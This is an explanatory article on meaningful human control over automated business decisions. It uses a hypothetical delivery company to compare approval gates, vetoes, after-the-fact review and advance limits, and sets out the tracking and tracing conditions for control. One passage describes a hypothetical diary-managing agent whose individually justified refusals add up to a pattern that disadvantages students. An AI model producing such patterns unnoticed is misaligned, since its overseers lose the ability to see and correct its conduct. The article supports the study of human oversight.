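# Meaningful human control over automated business decisions

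## Automated decisions in business and the origin of the phrase

Meaningful human control means that people control an automated system well enough to guide what it does and for someone to be fairly answerable for the result. Exactly what this requires is disputed. The phrase originated in 2013 in a campaign about weapons that could select and attack targets on their own. It is now also used in medicine, driving and business, where companies now use software to pay bills, refuse refunds, close accounts and sort job applications. These companies often say that a person remains in control. Whether that is true depends on what the person can see and change, and when, which in turn depends on how the software gets from data to a consequence.

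### From input to action

An automated decision is an outcome for a person or firm that software produces, or would produce if nobody intervened. The definition includes the second case because merely having the power to intervene does not make the software's output a clerk's own decision.

Most automated business decisions follow the same few steps. The software takes data about the case (the input) and applies either a rule or a model to it. A rule is an instruction that a person wrote, such as "pay the invoice if the amount matches the order". A model is a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases. Nobody wrote its individual weightings, and even its makers may struggle to explain why it treats two similar cases differently. A model usually produces a score, such as a number between 0 and 1. The software compares the score with a threshold to get a yes or a no, then takes an action,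 such as making a bank transfer, sending an email or locking an account.

The threshold reflects a judgement about whom the company would rather wrong. Suppose a model scores couriers for fraud and its scores are accurate, so that nine in ten couriers who score 0.9 are cheating. Let *p* be the score, *W* the harm of suspending an honest courier and *M* the harm of leaving a cheat at work. Suspension does less expected harm than inaction when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*). A company that regards a wrongful suspension as nine times as bad as a missed fraud should suspend only above 0.9, while one that regards the two as equally bad should suspend above 0.5. Data cannot settle the ratio of *W* to *M*. Someone at the company chose it, either deliberately or unknowingly by accepting the vendor's default setting.

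### Four decisions at one company

Imagine a company that delivers groceries in several European cities. Four of its automated decisions will serve as examples from here on.

A packaging supplier sends the company an invoice. Software compares the amount and bank account number with the order, the supplier's file and the warehouse's record of what arrived, and pays if everything matches. This decision follows fixed rules and uses no score. In another case, a customer writes that a 30-euro order never came. The software checks the claim against the courier's location data and the customer's earlier claims, and refuses the refund.

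The third decision concerns a courier. A model checks for signs of fraud, such as deliveries the courier marked as complete while far from the address, and the software suspends the account once the score passes the threshold. The courier cannot work until someone lifts the suspension. The last decision concerns an applicant for an office job. A model compares the application with those of people the company hired in the past, and the software sends a rejection to everyone who scores below a cut-off.

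The company could also hand the refund request to an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions. The agent might read the customer's message, look up the order, open the courier's photograph of the doorstep, search the refund policy, write the refusal, send it, put a note on the customer's file and log a complaint against the courier. Nobody fixes that sequence beforehand, and what the agent finds at one step becomes the input to the next. So there is no single threshold for a person to set and no obvious moment to ask for their approval. A mistake at one step can also affect later steps. If each of ten steps is correct 99 times in 100, independently of the others, the whole sequence is correct only about 90 times in 100, although an agent may sometimes notice an early mistake and repair it. The agent's actions can also affect other decisions. The fraud model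 may take the logged complaint as an input, so that a refused refund helps to suspend a courier even though nobody at the company connected the two.

### A phrase from arms control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) credits Richard Moyes of Article 36 with coining it. The organisation was responding to a gap between two official statements. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence wrote that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be lawful if the system assessed the legal principles properly. In March 2013 a British minister assured Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control".

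The two statements are consistent only if "human control" means very little, as it can. In its April 2013 policy paper *Killer Robots*, the organisation Article 36 pointed out that nobody imagined even a fully autonomous weapon operating without a human having set some parameters of its mission, and argued that this alone was clearly not enough. The same holds for the delivery company, where somebody always set the threshold. Article 36 used "meaningful" to demand more: adequate information about the target and the effects of the attack, a positive action by a human to start it, and accountability for those who assessed the information and carried the attack out. It applied this demand to individual attacks, and held that control would cease to be meaningful once a weapon went through several attacks that each needed timely thought about target and context.

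The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on quickly. In November 2013, Article 36 was already asking delegates to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons at what point human control ceases to be meaningful. When 87 countries met in May 2014 for the convention's first meeting on autonomous weapons, the idea emerged as a major theme, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*. But *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that people were leaving out the words "over individual attacks", so one speaker might mean control over a weapon system and another control over certain functions of it.

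Some of this looseness was deliberate. Roff and Moyes (2016) started from two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the UN talks. The first was that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second was that a human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. They left the standard between these two points open. They explained that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the policy community still has to define the necessary control together, and they expected many of the answers to be political, with different parties preferring to draw the line in different places. They proposed some working elements, including predictable technology, accurate information for the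 user and the possibility of timely intervention, but conceded that it may be hard to specify how much of each is sufficient.

Leaving "meaningful" open to interpretation can keep people who disagree talking, but it is less useful to anyone who has to build something. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant, and so could not tell which regulations or design guidelines followed from it. They wanted a theory that would also cover civilian machines, and one of their opening examples is a driver who died in 2016 when a car in autonomous mode misclassified a white truck as a piece of the sky. As with weapons, they worried about how people could avoid unacceptable risks when a system acts with little human intervention, and who could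 be held responsible afterwards. Wood records that by 2026 the phrase had become central to research on medicine, driverless vehicles, and AI systems more broadly.

Meanwhile, diplomats changed their wording. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, says that states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and by preventing the system from significantly modifying its mission parameters without human intervention. Wood suspects that some states found the older phrase too politicised, and argues that the underlying idea survived the change.

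It is harder to say how much of it survived the final round of negotiation. The group adopted its report by consensus in September 2026. In the automatic transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair speaks of "control and human judgment", and Austria complains that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey had stated that such references create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. In November the review conference failed to agree on negotiating a treaty and gave the experts two more years of drafting, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In its response, the Red Cross still called for "meaningful human control". The weapons debate has therefore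 not produced a finished standard that companies could use.

### The button and the light

A person whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on" does not have meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow this example from the security scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The person takes part in the process, since nothing happens without the push. But if the light were wired directly to the switch, every outcome would be the same without the person. Whatever turns on the light therefore controls the outcome, and the person only adds a short delay.

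At the delivery company this could be an accounts clerk who sees a green tick beside each invoice and clicks "pay" several hundred times a day. If the clerk always clicks when there is a tick and never when there isn't, the clerk has no control over the payments, even if the company's managers sincerely believe that a human approves each one. A second clerk might be able to open the order, have time to compare the bank account number with the one on file, and sometimes decline to pay. This clerk presses the same button, but with more information and options. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add some less visible ways to fall short of meaningful control. A person may influence one part of a process but not a morally more important part, may be psychologically unable to respond properly in the circumstances, or may misunderstand what the system can do.

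### Three words, several readings

Philosophers have proposed conditions that would distinguish the two clerks, and legislators have written their own wording. But the phrase itself is ambiguous to begin with. Philosophers have analyzed it word by word and found several readings of each word.

"Meaningful" can describe the control, as in the case of the clerks, or the human. Someone without medical training cannot properly check software that reads X-rays, however much time and authority the hospital grants, and someone who has never seen a forged invoice may be little better at checking invoices. The word can also describe what people should keep control of, namely the things that matter in life. The case of the rejected applicant lends some support to this reading. If the model has learned from past hiring what a good employee looks like, the company has let a statistical pattern settle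 a question of value, even if the software applies the pattern without error.

"Human" might describe a manner of control, in which case a system could qualify with nobody watching it, provided that its outputs followed the reasons a thoughtful person would act on. More often it refers to particular people. For the suspended courier, the candidates include the engineer who built the fraud model, the analyst who reviews the flagged accounts, the government that decides what such models may do, and the courier, who has an interest in knowing which behaviour triggers the alarm. "Control" can apply to the model's outputs, the cases it learned from, the inputs it receives (including whether it sees an applicant's social media), or the company's decision to use a model for this purpose at all.

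Wood grants that each term can be unpacked separately, but holds that the debates have centred on control, meaning the relation between people and the machine's output, rather than on which humans are involved. That may be a fair account of the debates, but it leaves out a good deal for a business. The analyst who reviews suspended couriers probably did not choose the threshold, the training cases or the software, and a company could give that analyst an excellent screen and plenty of time without anyone examining those three choices.

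So a company that says a person controls its decisions still has to explain who that person is and what they know. It also has to explain whether they control the single refund or the threshold that produced a thousand refusals like it, and whether they act before the payment leaves the bank or a month later. Other open questions are how often the person changes the outcome when the software is wrong, and whether the effort is worth making for 30 euros. If the courier turns out to be honest, the company also has to decide which of its staff should answer for the lost wages.

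## Approving, vetoing, reviewing afterwards and setting limits

Companies usually describe a person's place in an automated process as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but these terms have never had one settled meaning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human was there to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorised the attack, and to machine learning, where people's labels and corrections help to train a model. The same words can therefore describe both a worker who labels training examples and a manager who could, in theory, overrule a hiring recommendation.

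Baum and Laux (2026) use that contrast in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* to argue against the spatial picture. They instead classify people by cause and effect, asking what the process would do without them.

### Gates and switches

They define a person as being in the loop when a decision process cannot effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution, which they compare to a gate. A company's approval gate works this way because no payment, email or suspension goes through until somebody approves it.

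A person is on the loop when the process produces its decision whenever nobody outside it steps in, but the person can prevent, change or override the decision or the process itself. The person is like a switch that can redirect the process but isn't needed for it to run. They can also intervene indirectly, as when a supervisor notices that a colleague approves everything and retrains the colleague or redesigns the colleague's screen.

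People on the loop differ in when they can act. A person with a veto can stop or change an individual decision before it takes effect, but the decision goes ahead if they don't act in time. Reviewers check decisions afterwards, through daily logs or weekly audits, and change how the system makes future decisions, for example by adjusting a threshold or having the model retrained. People can also control the decision process by setting limits before the system makes any decisions. They specify what the system may do, to whom and up to what amount, and revise those limits after seeing how it behaved.

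Baum and Laux understand review a little more narrowly than a business would. A reviewer who finds that the software wrongly refused a refund a week ago will want to pay it as well as fix the rule. On their account, the late payment is best read as a new decision, because the refusal was in effect for that week. The delay hardly matters for a 30-euro refund, but it does matter for a courier who has lost a week's wages.

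Every design choice constrains what a system does later. Baum and Laux distinguish limits set in advance from these choices by three features: people set the limits while the system is in use, set them for one particular deployment, and can revise them after inspecting what the system did. A threshold that a vendor builds into its product and nobody can revise is part of the design. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) lists what such limits include for an AI agent: the purposes of the task, the prohibited actions and data, the values to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which the agent must hand back to a human. Those conditions can create an approval gate. For example, the delivery company might let its agent refuse refund claims of up to 50 euros but require a clerk's approval for anything larger.

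The same paper gives a reason for acting on the process. Its hypothetical example is an agent that manages a research leader's diary and declines meetings, each time for a good reason. Over a week, most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would object to this pattern, but could inspect any one refusal and find nothing wrong.

### The courier's suspension

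Suppose the fraud model gives a courier a score above the threshold. The table shows who could act and what happens if they don't.

| Position | Who acts | When | If that person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | A fraud analyst | Between the score and the suspension | The courier keeps working |
| Veto | A fraud analyst | Within, say, two hours of the score | The software suspends the account |
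| After-the-fact review | A team leader who samples last week's suspensions | Days after the suspension | The suspension stands, and the model treats the next courier the same way |
| Limits set in advance | The operations manager, who might forbid suspensions over a single day's deliveries | Before the model runs, and at each revision | The software suspends everyone above the existing threshold |
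| Appeal | The courier, then whoever handles appeals | Once the courier learns of the suspension | The suspension stands |

An appeal is a review started by the person the decision affects. It fits within the existing four positions, because the classification depends on what a person's act does to the process, regardless of who prompted it. Most appeals come after the decision has taken effect. Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, describes this arrangement on online platforms, where software may make the initial decision about a post and a human becomes involved only afterwards. But if the delivery company announced suspensions three days ahead, the person handling an appeal could still have time to stop one, and would then hold a veto. Once the account is locked, that person may be the approver of a different decision, the reinstatement, which cannot happen without their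 consent.

An appeal also brings in information from somebody who knows whether the courier was at the door. Its weakness, shown in the last column, is that it depends on the courier knowing about the decision and thinking an objection is worth the trouble.

Reviewing decisions afterwards improves a system only if somebody feeds the findings back into it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they read conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of this feedback before exposing students to any changes, so it went into the model only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, even after the researchers had improved the tutors'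 screens. Faas and colleagues classify the tutors as on the loop, which seems generous for the weeks before that single update, when their comments changed nothing that a student saw.

### Why a veto is more than a looser approval

Engineers were ranking such arrangements long before anyone applied them to refunds. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation, the remote control of underwater machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens developed it further in 2000. At level 5 of their scale, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to object before acting by itself. Because the levels are numbered consecutively, this can look like a small change, the same size as the one from level 4 to level 5.

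Baum and Laux think that the human's role changes in kind between those two levels. At level 5 the human is necessary for every outcome, and at level 6 only for the outcomes that he or she changes. Suppose the model flags 100 couriers in a day, all with scores of 0.9 or more, and the analyst has time to check 40. With an approval gate, the other 60 keep working, and if the scores are accurate, at least 54 of them are probably cheats. With a veto, the software suspends all 60, including perhaps six honest couriers whose cases nobody has opened. The analyst uses the same screen and checks the same 40 cases in both versions. The only difference is what happens when the analyst does nothing, which determines whom the shortage of analysts harms.

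Vetoing differs from approving in every case the analyst leaves alone, because silence under a veto ends in a suspension once the window closes, however long it was. One might still call the break artificial, and this is right about the analyst's influence, which comes in degrees. A veto window of a month feels much like an approval gate, and a window of three seconds is hardly a veto at all. When the analyst does use the veto, the roles coincide, since that courier's outcome depends on a human act just as it would at a gate. The distinction also does not rank the two roles, and Baum and Laux offer it as a complement to the levels. An analyst with a month and good records may well have more influence than one who must approve 400 cases before lunch.

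Practitioners tend to treat human control as a matter of degree. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) quotes one who supports keeping humans in the loop in the energy industry, but expects that as confidence builds, companies can "incrementally release the human". Some programmers have already begun to do this with Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users shift from checking each action towards automatic approval, and interrupt more often when something seems unusual. They therefore rely less on approving actions in advance and more on vetoing them. The agent also pauses to ask for clarification more often than humans interrupt it, so some human checks still come before the agent acts, but the software now determines when they happen.

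Baum and Laux doubt that "release" makes the human's job easier, because a person on the loop has to stay alert without the engagement that comes from taking part.

Rankings of AI agents' autonomy still use a single scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) orders agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The approver is at level 4 of 5, above the consultant, who still gives feedback on the agent's plans. A level-4 agent plans and works alone, stopping only when it needs something like a password or a signature on a consequential step. At level 5, the observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. A few of a level-4 agent's actions therefore depend on the approver, who may have no say in the rest, and a single level number does not show this difference. The delivery company's refund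 agent might need a clerk's approval to send money but no one's approval to log a complaint against the courier.

### Four hard cases

An accounts clerk who clicks "pay" at every green tick is in the loop by this definition, because the payment needs the click, but the clerk controls nothing. Baum and Laux would count the click as a gate, however routine. One test for a gate is to ask what happens when the clerk is off sick. If the invoices pile up, the click is a gate. If the software treats an invoice as approved after 24 hours without an answer, the company has a veto, even though the button says "approve".

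A reviewer with a veto may watch a morning's suspensions, find them all sound and change nothing. Baum and Laux accept that this reviewer has made no causal difference to any courier, but deny that the watching was pointless, because the reviewer would have stopped a faulty suspension. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists doing nothing among the decisions an overseer can reach after assessing the risk. However, a reviewer who slept through the morning would have left the same suspensions in place, so the company cannot tell the two reviewers apart by the outcomes. It has to find out what each would have done with a faulty suspension.

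Suppose next that the software holds the day's suspensions in a batch overnight for checking. Baum and Laux class this as real-time correction rather than after-the-fact review, even though several hours pass between the score and the check, because somebody can still intervene before the decisions take effect. Their own example is a little awkward, because they describe decisions "released only after batch review". If the review must happen before anything leaves, then by their reasoning about mandatory sign-offs the reviewer is a gate. By the sick-day test, the reviewer has a veto if the batch goes out at eight in the morning whether or not anyone has looked at it.

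The job applicants are the hardest case. Say 400 people apply, a model ranks them, and a recruiter sees the top 20 and picks five to interview. Nobody gets an interview without the recruiter, who is plainly a gate for that decision. But the other 380 applicants, 95 per cent of the total, are rejected without any human involvement, even though the company could truthfully say that a recruiter chooses everyone it interviews. The human's role depends on which process one is asking about. Baum and Laux illustrate this with a self-driving car, whose driver may have to confirm each lane change, be able to override the route, and be far too slow to influence emergency braking. If the recruiter can scroll down to number 21 before the rejections go out, they have a veto on paper, but they may never use it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor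 (EDPS), warns that the filtered options in decision-support systems can steer a choice before the human makes it, in ways that are not always apparent.

### Judging through the system's summary

Two analysts in the same position can check a decision very differently. Suppose one looks at the courier's location trace, the doorstep photographs and the customers' messages, and forms a view. The other reads only a short summary from the fraud system, which lists 14 deliveries marked complete more than 300 metres from the address. If the courier's phone kept losing its signal among tall buildings, the trace will show the location jumping across a river and back, and the first analyst may guess why. The summary doesn't show those jumps, so the second analyst has no reason to question the distances.

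Baum and Laux treat this as a separate dimension from the causal one. They call human and machine complementary when each forms a judgement separately and the two judgements are combined only at the decision, as when a judge weighs a risk score alongside the law and the particulars of the case. They call the pair hybrid when the human forms a judgement using the system and could not have reached one with the same content without it, as when a surgeon relies on a display that marks otherwise invisible tissue boundaries. This dependence is useful to the surgeon but a handicap for a reviewer, because a check is most valuable when the system is wrong and the person can still be right.

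Either kind of judgement can go with either causal role. One of their examples is a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. The clinician has an on-the-loop role, because the system issues alerts by itself and the clinician can override its priorities. Over time, though, the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow the system's predictions, so the system partly shapes how the clinician sees risk, even when the clinician overrides an alert.

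The test for independence is whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means, and Baum and Laux grant that the answer is a matter of degree. The test seems too lenient for the analyst with the summary, who could in principle have opened the location trace. A company would learn more by asking whether the analyst did open it, and whether that was before or after seeing the score. The order matters because of anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The EDPS adds that a recommendation already contains a series of smaller decisions about which data are relevant and what follows from them. It wants organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

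### Holding a position and doing the job

Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and to intervene where that would substantially reduce the risks. They regard this as an on-the-loop role. Having to approve every payment therefore does not by itself make a clerk an overseer. A clerk who reads the invoices and refuses the bad ones can also be an overseer, but then has two roles, running the process and monitoring it, and may lack the distance to monitor it well.

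One remedy is to have someone else monitor the overall pattern of decisions. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight to find trends across many cases, and compliance oversight to enforce regulations and contracts. They stress that these are roles, and one person may combine them. Adding people does not automatically help, because when they worked through a hiring example with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would be spread between the two without clearly belonging to either.

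Baum and Laux argue that the right causal position is typically necessary for effective oversight but never sufficient. The person also needs the ability, information and authority to use that position, and experiments are needed to show how often real reviewers do so. A well-prepared analyst who can veto suspensions may protect couriers better than one who approves every suspension out of habit, although only the second analyst's company can say that no courier loses work without a human's approval.

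## What makes control meaningful

A person can hold an approval gate or a veto and still control nothing, as when an analyst approves a wrongful suspension out of habit. To explain what separates this analyst from one who would catch the error, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions, tracking and tracing, and regard both as necessary for meaningful human control. Their account is influential but has rivals. Both men helped to edit a research handbook on the subject, and even its *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) leaves the exact meaning of the phrase open.

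### Guidance control

The account starts from an old puzzle about free will, which is how anyone can be responsible for their actions if everything people do has causes in their genes, brain and upbringing. Philosophers called compatibilists answer that a person can be responsible for an action that has such causes, depending on the kind of control they have over it. This view suits a theory about machines because it allows that people who hand a decision to software may still be responsible for it, depending on how the arrangement works. If responsibility required a special human power that escapes ordinary causation, people would not be responsible for any decision they handed to a machine.

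Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the theory of guidance control, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that produced the action is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is moderately responsive if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would register a strong reason to act differently and lead the person to act on that reason.

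Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a neighbour collapse in the street, agree that they ought to help, and be unable to go outside. The mechanism that produces their behaviour does not respond to that reason, so they are not to blame. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This means seeing that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for this, and having good evidence for both beliefs. A manager who knowingly settles a dispute by tossing a coin owns the coin toss in this sense, and so cannot shift blame for the result to the coin.

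Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of how a single mind works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a decision-making mechanism can also include things outside a person's head. When the delivery company decides whether to pay an invoice, the mechanism consists of the model, the clerks, their screens and the payment rules. The whole mechanism has to respond to reasons and belong to somebody.

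### Nozick's test and the tracking condition

They use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what it means for such an arrangement to respond to reasons. Suppose a viewer is watching Roger Federer win a Wimbledon final, goes to make coffee, and comes back to see him serve for the match. The viewer switches off, sure that Federer is champion. In fact, rain had interrupted play, the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, and Federer won the real match later. The viewer's belief was true and reasonable but not knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

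Nozick therefore requires more than a true belief. For a person to know some proposition P, two further conditions must hold:

- If P were not the case, the person would not believe P.
- If P were the case, the person would believe P.

A belief that meets both follows the facts as the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature. Nozick calls this tracking.

The tracking condition for meaningful human control requires a system to follow both the relevant facts and the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on crisis-management technology, calls these world-tracking and reason-tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that the system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, so a company that merely hopes its software follows the right reasons has not met the condition. They do not require perfection, so a probabilistic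 model can qualify, and people have to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

### The scanned invoices

Suppose the delivery company buys a model that blocks invoices it scores as likely forgeries. The vendor trained it on 10,000 of the company's old invoices, of which 200 were forged. Most of the forgers had altered a paper invoice and scanned it, so 196 of the 200 forgeries were scans. Honest suppliers nearly always sent electronic files, and only 49 of their 9,800 invoices were scans. The model therefore learned to block scans. It classifies 9,947 of the 10,000 old invoices correctly, or 99.5 per cent, and catches 98 per cent of the forgeries.

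Nozick's two conditions become two tests of the model:

- The false-alarm test: if this invoice were not forged, the system would not block it.
- The miss test: if this invoice were forged, the system would block it.

A model that correctly blocks a forged scan fails the false-alarm test if it would also have blocked a genuine invoice for the same amount that the packaging supplier sent from an office scanner. This model would have, because nothing it responds to would have changed. It does better on the miss test, since it stops every forger who uses a scanner, but it still fails because it would miss a forgery produced as a clean electronic file.

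Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to give the right answer "in a great variety of possible worlds", including worlds in which the property that matters and the feature that usually accompanies it do not occur together. A model that is right only when forged invoices are scanned and genuine ones are not is tracking scanning rather than forgery. This requirement answers the vendor, who might complain that the imagined case is unfair because a genuine invoice would probably have arrived as an electronic file, as honest invoices usually do, and the model would have let it through.

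The model's score of 99.5 per cent is very weak evidence that it detects forgeries rather than scans, because a perfect detector of each would disagree on only 53 of the 10,000 old invoices. A model that blocked nothing would score 98 per cent. The difference matters when circumstances change. If forgers start sending half their invoices as electronic files, the model will catch only about half of the forgeries, and a small supplier who can only send scans will go unpaid month after month. The company could find this out beforehand by scanning a batch of genuine invoices, saving some known forgeries as clean electronic files, and checking which ones the model blocks.

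Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point with a classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It relied on the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The researchers in the original experiment, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes, built the bad classifier on purpose, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account makes it sound like an accident of training. They picked 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, to find out whether people would notice. They then showed their subjects ten predictions, eight of them correct. More than a third of the subjects trusted the classifier, and slightly fewer than half mentioned snow as a possible cue. Trust fell substantially once the subjects saw explanations of individual predictions. The sample was small,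 and an experiment with a deliberately broken classifier cannot show how often real ones break in this way. But the result gives some reason to doubt that a clerk who sees mostly correct blocks will work out what produces them.

A model that did detect forgery would meet only half of the tracking condition. Suppose the finance director learns that week-long blocks are driving small suppliers towards bankruptcy, and decides to pay doubtful invoices under 200 euros immediately. If nobody can get the software to do this, the system still tracks the facts but no longer the director's reasons.

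A company can sometimes improve tracking without changing the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists, which planners can arguably keep under control by giving it separate lanes. Similarly, a model that cannot tell a supplier's real request to change bank details from a fraudster's will do less harm if suppliers can change those details only through a verified login.

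### Tracing the system to somebody who understands it

A system could respond well to reasons and still belong to nobody, like the victim of brainwashing. The tracing condition rules this out. Its name comes from the way philosophers judge a drunk driver, who may be in no state to control the car at the moment of the crash, but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's earlier choices to a whole chain of people and machines. At least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system must meet both of these requirements:

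- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The same person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

In the case of the scanned invoices, suppose the vendor's developers know that nearly all the forgeries in the archive were scans. They warn in their technical notes that the model may be relying on the file format. They do not feel answerable for any blocked payment, because they assume the customer's finance team will check each one. At the delivery company, the head of finance has signed a policy accepting responsibility for every block. But she believes the model compares fonts, totals and account numbers as a trained examiner would, so she treats a block as near proof of forgery.

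The developers understand the model and the head of finance accepts responsibility for it, but nobody does both, so the system fails the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who accept responsibility for it but overestimate what it can do.

One person must meet the tracing condition, even when the vendor and the company together seem to meet all its requirements. Tracing is partly a way to find the right person to blame, but it is also meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm. The developers could predict the wrongful blocks but have no reason to look for them, while the head of finance would want to stop them but does not know they exist.

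The phrase "in a position to understand" is open to interpretation, but the example of the commanders suggests that it requires more than access to information. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a lack of training or experience as enough to put somebody out of that position. The head of finance could have read the technical notes, but if access were enough, a vendor could satisfy the condition by emailing a document. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system has a duty to find out beforehand whether it will let him do what he ought to do, and that its designers have a duty to make it possible for him to find out. By that standard, the head of finance should have asked what the model responds to before she signed, and the vendor should have been able to tell her in terms an accountant can follow.

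### Distant controllers and bad ends

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons, but these need not be the reviewer's. Suppose a clerk wants to pay a friendly supplier early, and the software blocks the payment because the finance director has set a 30-day rule. The software may still be under meaningful human control, because it responds to the director's reasons, even though it overrides the clerk. The reasons could also come from designers or legislators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, which leaves room to argue that low-stakes decisions may need nobody present.

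They also accept that a commander can have meaningful human control over a weapon while knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war and using it anyway to gain an advantage. The business equivalent might be a manager who sets the refund software to refuse every first request because most customers do not write twice. The software does what the manager wants, and the manager knows how it works and who will have to answer for it. It is therefore under full human control, even though customers lose money they are owed.

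A person with bad intentions can still have meaningful control over a system. Otherwise, a manager who used software to save money by wearing customers down could plead that the software had been out of control. It therefore makes sense to treat control as necessary for an acceptable system but not sufficient. However, the condition for control requires the system to follow *moral* reasons, and saving money in this way is hardly a moral reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that the commander's weapon responds to the "(wrong) relevant moral reasons" of the person using it, which rather stretches the meaning of "moral reasons".

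### The reasons people act on and the reasons they have

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp examined this ambiguity in 2022. A motivating reason is a consideration that a person believes they are acting on. A normative reason is a consideration that actually counts for or against an action, whether or not anyone notices it. A head of finance might want to withhold a payment because she mistakenly believes the invoice is forged. A system that followed her motivating reasons would withhold the money, while one that followed the normative reasons would pay.

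Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons. People with an irresistible addiction always act on a motivating reason, their craving, but they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. If acting on one's motives were enough for guidance control, these people would have it, and the theory would fail to explain one of the cases it was meant to explain.

But normative reasons also raise a problem, which Baum and colleagues discuss. On some moral theories these reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that if an action would make the world better, everyone has a reason to do it. If late payment would ruin a small supplier, the clerk, the finance director and the developer all have the same reason to prevent it. A system that pays on time tracks this reason, but that does not show whose reason it is tracking, so tracking cannot help identify the person in control.

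Baum and colleagues answer that people have particular reasons because of their roles. A finance director has a particular reason to pay the company's debts because it is their job, even if the ultimate reason for paying debts would apply to anybody. They concede that this restricts the theory to cases where somebody holds such a role. The restriction should matter little in a company, since jobs come with duties, although an AI agent that one department sets up and three others use may have no obvious principal. Veluwenkamp prefers the simpler solution of no longer using tracking to identify responsible people. Tracking would then show whether the system responds to good reasons, and tracing alone would show who is responsible for it.

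The simpler answer, that only normative reasons count, seems right, but it brings "under control" closer in meaning to "well behaved" than the original account did. It implies that the software that refuses every first refund request no longer meets the tracking condition, so the software is not under meaningful human control. The manager is still responsible, because the refusals can still be traced to the manager.

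Following only normative reasons also looks wrong in some cases. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is not clear that the car should refuse to drive him. A grocery company would face the same question if its software declined to sell a customer a third bottle of wine. Somebody has to decide when the software should defer to what people want, and the tracking condition does not specify this.

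### When the reasons do not settle the choice

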